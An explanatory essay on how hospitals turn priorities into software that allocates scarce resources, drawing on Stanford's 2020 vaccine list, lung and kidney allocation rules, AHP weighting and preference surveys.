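# Encoding a hospital's priorities in software that allocates scarce resources

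## What has to be translated, and where meaning is lost

Hospitals regularly run short of resources such as donor organs, intensive care beds, operating slots, ventilators or vaccines. When there are too many candidates for staff to rank by hand, a computer program often ranks them. Someone first has to encode the hospital's priorities, which are the reasons it accepts for serving one person or use before another when there is not enough for all. Turning a committee's priorities into a list of names takes several steps, and each can change the result. A vaccine list that Stanford Medicine, the academic medical centre in Palo Alto, California, drew up in December 2020 went wrong at more than one of these steps.

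### Stanford's vaccine list

Stanford Health Care's *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit* (2020) put the first delivery at 3,900 doses for the main organisation and 975 for its ValleyCare branch, which staff and press rounded to a total of 5,000. Stanford's published plan, as quoted in Newser's *Stanford to Doctors*, gave priority to staff who care directly for patients, staff with the highest exposure to the virus and staff with an elevated risk of complications. Stanford then ranked its workforce by a formula, and seven of some 1,300 residents and fellows were included in the first wave. Residents are medical school graduates in specialist training, and fellows are doctors training further in a sub-specialty. Many of them were treating COVID-19 patients, and the hospital was recruiting them for extra intensive care shifts. An internal email to paediatrics trainees, quoted in The Washington Post's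 *Stanford apologizes for coronavirus vaccine plan that left out many front-line doctors* (2020), said its senders "had been told that residents and fellows would be in the first wave".

The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) includes a slide, confirmed by Stanford Health Care, that shows the formula. Each employee received a score between 0 and 3.48 based on age, the prevalence of COVID-19 and state public health guidelines, and a higher score meant an earlier dose. According to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, employees earned age points if they were 65 and older or 25 and younger. Jobs and departments earned points for the prevalence of COVID-19, the percentage of positive tests and the share of coronavirus tests collected. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm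 Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) noted that prevalence and percent positive seem oddly similar, and questioned how well a share of tests reflects anyone's risk.

There was no machine learning in any of this. People wrote the rules and the software carried them out, as Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, took care to point out. (The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such failures, describes a "rules-based formula" and then files the technique under machine learning.)

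Mary Leonard, who chairs the paediatrics department, gave one of two explanations for the trainees' low scores. She wrote that the formula did place most residents and fellows within the first 10,000 doses, but that leaders had not recognised that almost none would fall within the first 5,000, "given the impact of age on the allocation". That fits the slide, since most residents are older than 25 and decades younger than 65.

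The other explanation comes from the trainees. According to a chief resident's email, reported in NHPR's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020), the leaders said that the formula used the location or unit where a person works, and residents apparently had no location on record. An email obtained by Palo Alto Online for *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020) adds that they therefore received zero points. Alisha Tolani, a chief resident, explained in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020) that residents rotate between units and so don't belong to any one of them. Stanford's spokesperson declined to confirm the details. Published descriptions of the slide mention departments and job roles but no "location" field,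 so it is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that a missing location cost residents their department points.

Both explanations may be true, but they call for different repairs. If age caused the problem, somebody has to change the points, but if the blank field caused it, somebody has to complete the staff records and the points could stay the same.

What the leaders knew before the launch is disputed. The chief residents wrote on Thursday 17 December that leaders had identified the error on Tuesday and decided not to revise the list. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, declined to tell The Stanford Daily whether leaders had known of an error in the formula. He said that the lists "were intended for review" but became "published and interpreted as final", and that corrections began on Thursday morning. In Friday's apology to staff, the leaders conceded that they should have acted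 more swiftly to address the errors, which is consistent with the residents' account but does not prove it.

Stanford gave the first injections that same Friday, while trainees protested in the lobby. ProPublica (2020) reported that the chair of surgery asked colleagues on the list to bring a resident who sees patients and give that resident their place. One protesting doctor described the rest of the day as first come, first served until the doses ran out. Stanford then dropped the formula and asked department heads to name the people at highest risk. Its new scheme sorted workplaces into three levels of exposure. By Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received their first dose.

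Other hospitals had used simpler rules. UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco put everyone who worked in its COVID-19 units and emergency rooms, including cleaners, into one group, and a surgical fellow there got her early appointment by lottery. Nurses and medical residents made up just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated. Karen Hao, who covered the story for MIT Technology Review, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that many of the hospitals she contacted considered only a person's department. Such a rule ignores a good deal, such as a nurse's age or illnesses, but mistakes in it are easy to find.

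### The kinds of allocation software

Hospitals turn to computers partly because elaborate formulas are hard to apply by hand. *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference* makes this point about vaccines, where the more data a scheme considers, the harder it is for people to work out the order of priority themselves. The programs in use or on offer fall into four kinds, which differ mainly in where they encode the priorities.

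A fixed rule encodes priorities in the order of its criteria. UCSF's rule used a single criterion, where a person works, and a kidney programme that ranks candidates by the date they needed to start dialysis also uses just one. Anyone can apply such a rule by hand and check the result.

A composite score turns each recorded fact into points and adds them up, so the point values set the priorities. Stanford's formula worked this way. A composite score lets a hospital take many considerations into account at once, but nobody can tell from the point values who will rank highest.

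An optimiser compares whole allocations, rather than ranking people one at a time, and looks for the best one that breaks no rule. The priorities are encoded in the definition of "best" and in the rules. *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing* (2021) works out an example for vaccines, ventilators and antivirals, where people may qualify through more than one category. Suppose one dose is set aside for health workers and one for the medically vulnerable, and a diabetic nurse qualifies for both. If she takes the dose for the vulnerable and no other health worker is waiting, the remaining dose goes unused while a vulnerable patient gets nothing. The paper's rule allocates as many units as the eligibility requirements and priorities allow, and it gives nobody a reason to hide a category they qualify for.

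To build a learned model, a developer supplies past cases and a target to predict, and training produces a program whose priorities nobody wrote down. The choice of target matters a great deal. One model widely used in hospitals, for example, measured how ill patients were by their past spending. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are also learned models, but a hospital can give them its policy in ordinary sentences, though it is uncertain how the model will interpret them.

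### From intention to use

Whichever kind a hospital picks, its priorities pass through the same stages. People have an intention and write a policy. Someone turns the policy into a specification, the exact statement of what the software must do, and a programmer turns that into code. The code reads data and produces an output, and staff act on it. Each link has its own way of breaking:

1. From intention to written policy, the drafters choose a category that is wider or narrower than the reason behind it.
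2. From written policy to specification, an analyst has to put numbers on reasons that the policy merely lists, and so decides how much each one counts.
3. From specification to code, the programmer makes a slip, or settles a case that the specification never mentions, such as a tie.
4. From code to data, the fields that the code reads turn out to be empty, out of date or about something else.
5. From data to output, every single score is correct, yet the list, cut off at the number of units in stock, leaves out a group that nobody meant to leave out.
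6. From output to use, staff treat a draft as final, or depart from a sound list without recording why.

The fullest account of the step from intention to policy concerns the national rules that Stanford and every other American hospital worked under. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, started from three principles: maximise benefits and minimise harms, promote justice, and mitigate health inequities. In *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols*, Parker, Persad and Peek (2022) accept those principles but argue that the committee's own recommendations contradicted them. The committee's first phase covered "health care personnel", defined as everyone in a health care setting with potential direct or indirect exposure to patients or infectious materials. This group included an estimated 21 million people, laboratory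 scientists among them, and hospitals took it to mean anyone on their staff. The next phase used an age limit of 75, which put a healthy 75-year-old ahead of a 73-year-old with diabetes and advanced heart failure. The committee set no order within phases of up to 129 million people, and many health departments filled the gap with first come, first served.

Defenders of the age limit pointed to its simplicity, and a rule that staff can check at the door is useful in a mass campaign. Parker and colleagues answer that the document that proves a person's age could have shown a high-risk address just as easily. Their essay also bears on Stanford's list. The press often treated the vaccination of staff who saw no patients as a breach of the national rules, but hospitals were using their doses as the broad definition allowed. A Stanford administrator working from home may therefore have been eligible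 under the national rules before Stanford wrote its formula.

Stanford's translation lost meaning in other ways. Its plan named both exposure and risk of complications but, at least in the wording that Newser quotes, did not specify how much weight each should get. Sehgal said afterwards that the choice changes who gets priority. Giving more weight to the likelihood of severe illness moves younger workers down the list, while giving more weight to direct care of COVID-19 patients moves a different group down. The experts whom Ross and Brodwin consulted inferred that the formula favoured preventing deaths over preventing infections. They gave the example of a 68-year-old chief clinician who used to work on the wards and now sees patients by video. On paper, that clinician's age and job mean high risk, but the actual chance of catching the virus at work is close to nil.

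If the residents are right about the missing location, the failure was in the data. Leonard's remark about the 10,000 doses describes a failure in the output, because the same ranking might have drawn no protest with twice as many doses. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, thought a trial run would have exposed the problem at once. Sehgal's own explanation was that a list meant for review went out as final, which would be a failure in use.

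No coding error appears in the published accounts. Stanford managers told protesters that the algorithm "clearly didn't work", but the program may have added up every score correctly, exactly as specified.

### Verification, validation and faithfulness

Software engineers have separate names for the two checks at issue here. Verification asks whether the software does what the specification says. Validation asks whether the specification says what the institution wants. An invented fragment of a vaccine formula, two lines long, is enough to separate them:

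```
if the employee has a unit on record:  points = risk level of that unit
otherwise:                             points = 0
```

Suppose a tester enters a nurse from the intensive care unit, whose risk level is 3, and the software assigns 3 points. The tester then enters an employee with no unit, and the software assigns 0. Both results match the specification, so the software passes verification. Next, the tester enters a resident who works in intensive care this month and in the emergency room the next, and who therefore has no unit on record. The software again assigns 0, as specified, but a hospital that wants to protect its most exposed staff would want this resident to score high. The specification therefore fails validation. Checking the software against the specification can't reveal this problem, so someone who knows how residents work has to look at the result and object. By Hao's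 account, no residents were involved in making the formula at Stanford.

Software is faithful when it actually allocates resources the way the hospital's priorities call for, including in cases nobody foresaw. Even if the specification and the code are both sound, the results will be unfaithful if the staff records are a year old or managers publish the wrong draft.

An allocation can also be bad even when the software follows the hospital's priorities faithfully. Sharif Vakili, one of the protesting residents, argued that an outpatient eye doctor or a hospital administrator ran no more risk of infection than a supermarket cashier, and that health workers with no part in COVID-19 care should not get the very first doses. He objected to the priority itself, which a perfect translation would preserve. An anonymous neurology resident wrote in an email to NPR that the list showed the leaders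 saw front-line staff as an afterthought. If she was right, the formula came closer to Stanford's real priorities than the published plan did. The apologies and the quick reversal count against her reading, but we can't tell from the list alone, because a faulty translation of stated priorities and an accurate translation of unstated ones can produce the same list.

The running example is an invented hospital whose surgical committee has agreed on one sentence for its operating theatres: "The sickest first, nobody to wait more than a year, and make good use of theatre time." Few people would object to this sentence, but a programmer could not code it as it stands. "Sickest" might mean closest to death or in the most pain. The year could start at the family doctor's referral or at the surgeon's decision to operate. Good use of theatre time might mean few idle hours or many patients treated,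 and one long operation on a very sick patient can take the place of several short ones. The priorities can also conflict. If a week has one slot left, and one patient is on day 364 while another has just arrived and is far sicker, the sentence gives a reason to choose either one.

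## Finding out what the institution's priorities are

The surgical committee never decided how much a year of waiting should count compared with a more serious illness. Someone at the hospital still chooses who gets the week's last surgery slot, and after a few years those choices amount to an unwritten policy.

A precise policy can leave priorities unstated too. In 2018 the American rules for donor lungs sorted candidates into 36 classes in a fixed order. The rules were public, and a computer applied them with no discretion. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) calculated how much each consideration counted and found that the distance between hospitals counted far more than how ill the patient was. "Many folks were shocked to see how heavily it was weighted," recalled James Alcorn, a policy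 strategist at the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), in its *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation*. UNOS ran the national Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN).

### An inventory of unstated priorities

Before asking anyone what they value, an analyst can list the priorities the hospital already acts on. These priorities tend to show in decisions that the written policy doesn't cover.

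In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors, and the software often finds several sets of swaps that help the same number of people. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) points out that the standard program's choice among these tied sets depends on details of the solver, the routine that searches for the best answer. A patient can therefore miss out on a kidney for a reason no doctor would consider relevant.

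Defaults often stay in place after the reasons for them no longer hold. The American formula for allocating donor lungs took account of a patient's age only above 45. OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2020) for 23 October records that the committee's chair asked why the threshold was 45 when newer data pointed to 55. The analysts replied that they had updated the formula without reconsidering which variables it used, so the threshold had stayed the same.

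Missing values need the same attention. Stanford's residents apparently lost points because of a blank field, but staff may also leave a field blank on purpose. Some lung patients are "sensitised", meaning their antibodies would attack organs from many donors, and transplant centres record which donor antigens a patient can't accept. One committee member had a patient who was 100% sensitised, but the centre left many antigens off the record so that it would see more organ offers. A programmer who took the blanks to mean that this patient was easy to match would have been wrong, because the patient was very hard to match.

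Exceptions show where people thought the rule gave the wrong result. When a committee member suggested that the rare lung patient who had been a living donor could apply for an exception, the vice chair objected that review boards find it very hard to set such a priority on their own, especially since their members rotate. The past decisions of such a board may reflect conflicting priorities.

Last, staff have their own reasons for choices the policy doesn't cover. According to OPTN, one member said at the committee's meeting two days earlier that their centre avoids flying to collect organs if it can, because a transplant team from the centre had died in a plane crash. Surgeons' safety was not among the six attributes (recorded facts about a person or resource that the rule uses) the committee was weighing.

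At the invented hospital, an inventory might look like this:

| Where the analyst looks | What the analyst finds | Question for the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | The booking screen lists equally urgent patients by surname | Should the longer wait decide? |
| Defaults | Every referral starts as "routine" until a surgeon changes it | Who loses out when the surgeon is slow? |
| Missing values | Patients with no pain score sort below those who scored 1 | Does a blank mean no pain, or no visit yet? |
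| Exceptions | Managers moved 40 patients forward last year, 25 of them carers | Does caring for someone else count? |
| Silence | Bookers keep long operations off Friday afternoons | Is staff going home on time a priority? |

Nothing in the middle column is a priority until the committee accepts it. The surname order is an accident, and the committee will presumably drop it. The question of carers is harder to settle, because the managers may have seen something important that the committee forgot.

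### Inferring priorities from past decisions

An inventory of priorities doesn't show how much each one counts. One way to find out is revealed preference analysis, in which a statistician works back from past choices to the weights that would explain them.

The 2018 lung allocation rules were tiered, meaning they ranked candidates by one attribute first and used the next only to break ties. Candidates at hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor came before everyone further away, however ill those further away were. Within each distance zone, candidates were ranked by age group and blood type, and then by the Lung Allocation Score (LAS), a number from 0 to 100 that rises with the risk of dying on the waiting list and with expected survival after a transplant.

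Stewart and colleagues looked for a single formula that would produce nearly the same lists. They used the match runs of 2018, a match run being the ranked list of candidates that the system produces for one donated organ. Adult donors accounted for 6,466 of them, with 402 candidates each on average. The formula gave every candidate a score:

```
score =  a × LAS
       − b × distance in nautical miles
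       + c if the blood type is identical to the donor's, − c if not
       − d if the candidate is under 12
```

To find a, b, c and d, they used rank-ordered logistic regression, which treats a ranked list as a series of choices. The system put somebody first out of all the candidates, then somebody second out of all who remained, and so on down. At each step the model gives every remaining candidate a chance of coming next:

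```
chance of coming next = e^(own score) / sum of e^(score) over everyone remaining
```

If two candidates remain and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of coming next. Multiplying these chances down the list gives the probability of the whole order, and the computer searches for the values of a, b, c and d that make the real lists most probable. For adult donors, the values were 0.040, 0.007, 1.008 and 1.601. Twenty-five LAS points therefore add one point to the score, as does being 143 nautical miles closer.

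Across 2,359 of the match runs, the formula's order and the real order had an average rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical. In the worst run, the correlation was only 0.32.

A weight is the share of the total score that an attribute can contribute, so it can't be interpreted without knowing the attribute's range. The furthest candidate was 4,415 nautical miles from the donor, so distance could change a score by 0.007 × 4,415, or about 30.9 points. The LAS could change it by 3.8, blood type by 2.0 and age by 1.6, which gave distance 81% of the total. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports this figure and warns that it depends on a distance that centres might consider infeasible. With the same coefficients, a limit of 1,000 nautical miles would reduce distance's share to 48%, and a limit below about 550 would make it smaller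 than the share of the LAS.

The formula also smooths over the sharp zone boundaries in the real rules. Suppose two candidates have the donor's blood type, one with an LAS of 50 who is 200 nautical miles away and the other with an LAS of 90 who is 251 away. The real rules put the first candidate ahead because the second is one mile outside the zone. The formula scores them 1.608 and 2.851, which reverses the order. Under the real rules, distance made no difference within a zone but determined the order between zones. The coefficient of 0.007 is an average of these two effects that nobody chose.

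A serious objection to revealed preference is that past practice may include what the institution wants to stop. Stewart and colleagues concede that the judgments they recovered need not be the ones policymakers intended. The past decisions about lungs at least came from a published rule, whereas a hospital's old operating lists reflect the choices of individual bookers. If bookers gave earlier slots to patients who rang up to complain, the regression will pick that up. If nobody recorded the calls, the effect will be attributed to something correlated with complaining, such as living in a wealthier district. The method also can't show how much weight to give new criteria. The lung committee wanted to count height and sensitisation, which the old rules ignored, so there were no past decisions to learn from.

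OPTN used the analysis as a baseline for comparing new proposals, and as a possible fallback if the transplant community could not agree on anything else, rather than treating the 81% as a target. That seems the right way to use it.

Inverse optimisation applies the same idea to whole schedules. It takes the schedules that staff made and finds weights that would make them the best available, whereas an ordinary optimiser takes weights and finds the best schedule. Suppose that one week the bookers passed over a list with 6 more points of urgency because it would have left 3 more theatre hours idle. An hour was therefore worth at least 2 points to them. Another week they accepted 2 idle hours to gain 10 points, so an hour was worth at most 5. Each week's list narrows the range a little. Real bookers contradict themselves, so in practice the software looks for the weights that conflict least,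 in total, with their choices. It also needs data on every limit the bookers worked under. If theatre hours were idle because an anaesthetist was ill and nobody records the illness, the software will treat the idle hours as the bookers' preference.

### Comparing priorities in pairs

A hospital can avoid carrying over the priorities in its past decisions by asking people directly what matters. Most people can't say offhand what percentage of the weight urgency should get, but they can say which of two criteria matters more and roughly by how much. The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book, calculates weights from these comparisons, each rated from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

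Suppose the surgical committee rates urgency 3 against waiting time and 5 against efficient use of the theatre, and rates waiting time 2 against efficiency. Each reverse comparison is the reciprocal:

| | Urgency | Waiting | Efficiency | Cube root of the row's product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| Waiting | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Efficiency | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

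Each item's weight is the cube root of the product of the three entries in its row, divided by the sum of the cube roots, 3.80. Saaty's own procedure uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three items.

The committee's answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency is 3 times as important as waiting, and waiting is twice as important as efficiency, then urgency should be 6 times as important as efficiency, but the committee said 5. The consistency ratio measures this inconsistency. Multiplying the matrix by the weights, then dividing each result by its own weight, gives about 3.004, where perfectly consistent answers would give exactly 3. The excess divided by 2 (one less than the number of items) is 0.0018. Dividing that by 0.58, the typical value for random answers about three items, gives a ratio of about 0.003. By convention, people should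 reconsider their answers if the ratio exceeds 0.1. If the committee had rated efficiency twice as important as waiting and kept its other two answers, the ratio would have been 0.14.

A low ratio shows only that the answers agree with each other. An exchange rate makes it easier to see what they commit the hospital to. If urgency runs from 0 to 100 and the points for waiting rise evenly over a year, a full year's wait is worth 0.23/0.65 of the urgency scale, or about 35 points. The patient on day 364 gets the last slot unless the new arrival scores more than 35 points higher on urgency. This rule settles the conflict but breaks the committee's promise that nobody would wait more than a year, because enough very sick arrivals could now keep someone waiting for two years. The promise was a hard constraint, a condition that every allocation must meet regardless of other priorities, and the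 committee lost it by including waiting time in the comparison.

The lung committee used AHP on a national scale. OPTN gives the dates of the public exercise as 4 August to 1 October 2020. It drew 196 people, of whom 44% were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were patients, a group that included recipients' relatives. Participants compared six goals in pairs, making 15 comparisons, and then compared two kinds of placement efficiency. They took eight minutes on average.

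The groups' priorities differed considerably. Only the transplant hospital professionals ranked medical urgency first. Staff of the organisations that recover organs from donors ranked previous living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. The existing LAS gave survival on the waiting list twice as much weight as survival after a transplant. Members of the general public nearly reversed this, giving 36% of the weight to survival on the waiting list and 64% to survival after a transplant, while the hospital professionals gave them 56% and 44%.

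Alcorn set the community's results, with six groups counted equally, beside the weights from the revealed preference analysis. The committee had done the exercise too, and did it again after discussing the results. These are the published percentages, with the committee's second attempt in the last column:

| | 2018 rules, as inferred | Community | Committee, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7 | 18 | 29 |
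| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 13 |
| Age | 4 | 22 | 31 |
| Hard to match biologically | 5 | 18 | 17 |
| Previous living donor | none | 11 | 4 |
| Distance and efficiency | 81 | 10 | 6 |

The rows don't match exactly. For example, the 2018 rules put children under 12 behind everyone else for adult donors' lungs, whereas the question in the exercise was about favouring everyone under 18. But such differences could not explain the gap between 81% and 10%.

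The new numbers may not be fully reliable. The exercise defined "survival" as survival for one year, but several participants wrote that they had pictured two or three years. Committee members admitted that they would have answered differently about the longer term. One participant favoured a patient described as "medically harder to match" because they thought the phrase meant an exact match, which is close to the opposite. A non-clinician on the committee at first preferred efficiency over the same category, but changed their mind after hearing what it meant. Some patients found the exercise distressing and felt that they were playing God.

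The exchange rates caused the most trouble. Under the old rules, one LAS point was worth about 5.7 nautical miles. Under the committee's first set of answers, it was worth about 243. One member called this unsettling and said their answers would have been different if the comparisons had come with numbers. The 243-mile figure followed from a few harmless-sounding judgments like "strongly more important", and nobody had chosen it directly.

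The committee sensibly treated the weights as a draft. In October it went through the pairs one by one, taking informal polls. In one poll, fourteen members preferred urgency to placement efficiency, with one against and one undecided. One member, worried about so many changes at once, proposed keeping the existing weight on proximity, and UNOS staff pointed out that this would mean about 80%. According to OPTN, in November the committee sent analysts four sets of weights to simulate alongside the old rules before it chose the final weights. One set stayed close to the AHP result, another gave urgency and survival equal weight, and two were deliberately extreme, one with 40% on proximity and the other with 40% on biological difficulty. By then, staff had noticed that at 31% a child 5,000 nautical miles away would rank ahead of an adult in the donor's own hospital.

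### Choosing between described patients

People can also choose between two patients described on paper, so they don't have to think about "urgency" in the abstract. UNOS considered a method of this kind, called a discrete choice experiment, and decided that it works less well with patients.

Freedman and colleagues surveyed members of the public, recruited online, about priorities for kidney exchange. They first asked 100 people to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. People listed age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, though the instructions had used age as an example. The corresponding counts were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour such as drinking, and 44 and 9 for general health. Having dependants was a distant fourth, and the researchers kept only the top three.

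Each attribute had two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had taken one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs, and another 289 people judged every pair. They chose the otherwise healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank 94.0% of the time, and the 70-year-old with skin cancer in remission who drank heavily 6.4% of the time.

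The Bradley-Terry model turns such results into scores. It gives each patient type a positive number p, and assumes that type i beats type j with probability

```
p_i / (p_i + p_j)
```

With the favourite's score fixed at 1, the same young patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that the favourite would be chosen over that patient 1/1.236 of the time, or 81%. The least favoured type scored 0.003.

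These scores measure how reliably people prefer one patient to another, not how much a patient is worth, so a slight preference that everyone shares produces an enormous gap in scores. Nobody had asked, either, whether one favoured patient should come before two others. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest number of patients it can match, then requires any solution to match at least that many, and then looks for the set of swaps with the highest total score.

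In 20 simulations of five years of daily matching, the standard program and the new one both matched about 61.7% of pairs, but the new one matched the most favoured type nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, hardly changed the results. A hospital therefore seems to need only the order of the scores to break ties. Their sizes would matter a great deal in a composite score, where a large amount of one attribute can make up for a lack of another.

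Asking people about their priorities assumes that they would give the same answers next week. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking participants which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeating the same questions in a different order in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants almost never changed their answers on easy cases, but on controversial ones they departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time. In the larger of the two studies, only 5 of 52 participants were perfectly consistent. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, since participants took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. They were least consistent when their other answers suggested that they saw the two patients as nearly equal.

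Those were small samples, but Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found much the same with 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated cases 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. The researchers also trained a separate model on each person's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. Some people relied more and more on one attribute as the sessions went on, but it's impossible to tell from a record of their choices whether they were forming a settled view or getting tired.

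This inconsistency is less damaging than it sounds, because a person who flips between two nearly equal patients usefully shows that the case is close. An analyst can find such cases by asking some questions twice. Boerstler and colleagues studied individuals and did not test whether a group's average varies as much. The greater worry for a hospital is that both studies asked lay people about invented patients. It is unknown whether surgeons are more consistent about real ones.

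### Cost, bias and blind spots

| | Main cost | Likely bias | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | Years of good records and a statistician | Old habits pass into the new rule | The value of anything the old rule ignored |
| Comparing priorities in pairs | A few minutes from each participant | People picture different things behind the same word | Limits and thresholds |
| Choosing between patients | Many questions, and a designer who must pick the details | The designer's choice of attributes, and answers about strangers on paper | Why people chose as they did |

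The number of possible patient pairs grows quickly as attributes are added. Freedman and colleagues paid participants a dollar or less each, about $374 in all, but they used only three attributes with two values each. A fourth would have produced 16 patient types and 120 pairs, so larger studies show each person only a sample of the pairs. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) compares attributes instead of patients, so six attributes need 15 comparisons, however many values each has.

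The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) can't express thresholds, which people keep asking for. Lung committee members said that being hard to match should override urgency past a certain point, or that it mattered only at the extremes. A single number for "biology against urgency" can't capture either view. Asking about described patients can reveal a threshold, if the designer includes an extreme case.

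The methods work better together. At the invented hospital, the analyst could first fit a model to last year's theatre lists to show the committee what it is already doing. The committee could then compare its priorities in pairs, and the analyst could use the resulting weights to construct a dozen pairs of patients for it to judge, such as one on day 364 and one who is 40 points sicker. If the members disagree with the ranking their weights produce, they have to revise either the weights or their judgment of the patients. The lung committee member who found the exchange rates unsettling proposed something similar, a round of more concrete choices to refine the scores.

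## Deciding when people disagree about the priorities

The surgical committee agreed on "the sickest first" partly because a cancer surgeon could take it to mean closest to death and an orthopaedic surgeon could take it to mean in the most pain. The surgeons did not have to settle which meaning was right while staff booked operations by hand. Software has to sort the list by a number, so somebody must now pick one meaning or decide how much pain is equivalent to a given risk of death.

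Published policies contain phrases like this too. *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (White, 2020) is a model policy for rationing intensive care beds and ventilators. White recommends "heightened priority" for people who are vital to the public health response, and suggests either subtracting points from their scores (patients with lower scores come first) or using their occupation to break ties. The tie-break would put a respiratory therapist ahead only of patients with the same score, while subtracting two points could also put the therapist ahead of patients who are more likely to survive. Two hospital directors could both endorse "heightened priority" and not discover that they disagree until someone writes the code.

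When the weights are explicit, people can challenge them and analysts can simulate their effects. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* (2021) counts this visibility in favour of composite scores. But explicit weights may also break an agreement, because members who could accept an ambiguous sentence discover that their side has lost. A written rule is also easier to challenge in court than a surgeon's unspoken habit of favouring the young.

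Numbers can also hide a painful choice. David Robinson, whose book *Voices in the Code* follows a long dispute over how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States, calls them a "moral anesthetic", because "she had the higher score" sounds better than "we let the other patient go without". In the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, he adds that this is sometimes useful, since somebody has to act even when every option is bad. Leaving the priorities vague doesn't avoid the choice, because a programmer who receives an ambiguous sentence will pick a meaning, probably without telling anyone.

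### Ten years of argument over kidneys

In the early 2000s, the American rules offered kidneys from deceased donors mainly to the people who had waited longest. As a result, long-lasting kidneys often went to people with few years to live, while people with many years to live received short-lived kidneys and later needed another transplant. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*, which went out for public comment in 2012, dates the review of these rules to 2003.

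The kidney committee first considered ranking candidates by life years from transplant (LYFT), which is how much longer someone could expect to live with the kidney than on dialysis. It discussed the idea with surgeons, nurses and patients at a forum in Dallas in February 2007. Robinson describes that day in a panel discussion published in *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023). In a simulation, the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties rose from 7% to 23%, and the share going to people in their fifties fell by roughly half. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, objected that he had delayed his need for a transplant by looking after himself for decades, and that the new rule would penalise him for it.

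Supporters of LYFT also appealed to fairness. According to Robinson, doctors in particular thought that one year of life was as good as any other, so it was unfair to count one person's extra years for less than another's. The two sides disagreed about whether the rule should treat years of life equally or people equally, which data could not settle. Maximising life-years also favoured people with few other illnesses, often because they had received better medical care, and these people were more likely to be white and wealthy.

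The committee then tried a formula that gave each side something. OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008) proposed this score, in which D runs from 0 for the longest-lasting kidneys to 1 for the shortest-lasting:

```
score =  0.8 × (1 − D) × life-years gained
       + (0.2 + 0.8 × D) × years on dialysis
       + 0.04 × sensitisation (0 to 100)
```

For the best kidneys, one extra year of expected life counted for as much as four years on dialysis. For the worst, life-years counted for nothing. One of OPTN's illustrations is a 55-year-old with diabetes who could expect to live 4.0 years on dialysis and 7.6 with a transplant, a gain of 3.6. Suppose this patient has been on dialysis for eight years and competes with a 30-year-old who would gain ten years and has been on dialysis for one, and neither is sensitised. The younger patient gets the best kidney by 8.2 points to 4.5, and the older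 patient gets the worst by 8 to 1. The order switches when D is about 0.35. (The full calculation also counts a year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year, which this example leaves out.)

The committee gave up on LYFT after a second forum in 2009. The reason given in the 2012 proposal is complexity. A candidate's priority could change greatly from one donor to the next, and transplant centres said they couldn't keep everyone's medical tests up to date. Robinson puts more weight on unfairness to older patients. In a talk with Alex Rosenblat, he says the committee abandoned the pure version after Grawe's speech, which fits with the inclusion of dialysis time in the 2008 formula. Both reasons probably mattered, but anyone who wants to revive LYFT needs to know which was decisive, because better software could solve the complexity but not Grawe's objection.

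In 2011 the committee proposed a simpler system, in which the best 20% of kidneys would go first to the 20% of candidates with the longest expected survival, and the rest would go first to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. Older people would have kept roughly the same chance of a transplant, though usually with an older kidney. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), the government objected that using age so explicitly in a federally funded programme violated the Age Discrimination Act. Under the proposal, a 41-year-old would have had priority over a 40-year-old for a 56-year-old donor's kidney. After taking legal advice, the committee dropped age matching and kept only the rule for the best 20% of kidneys, which it called longevity matching.

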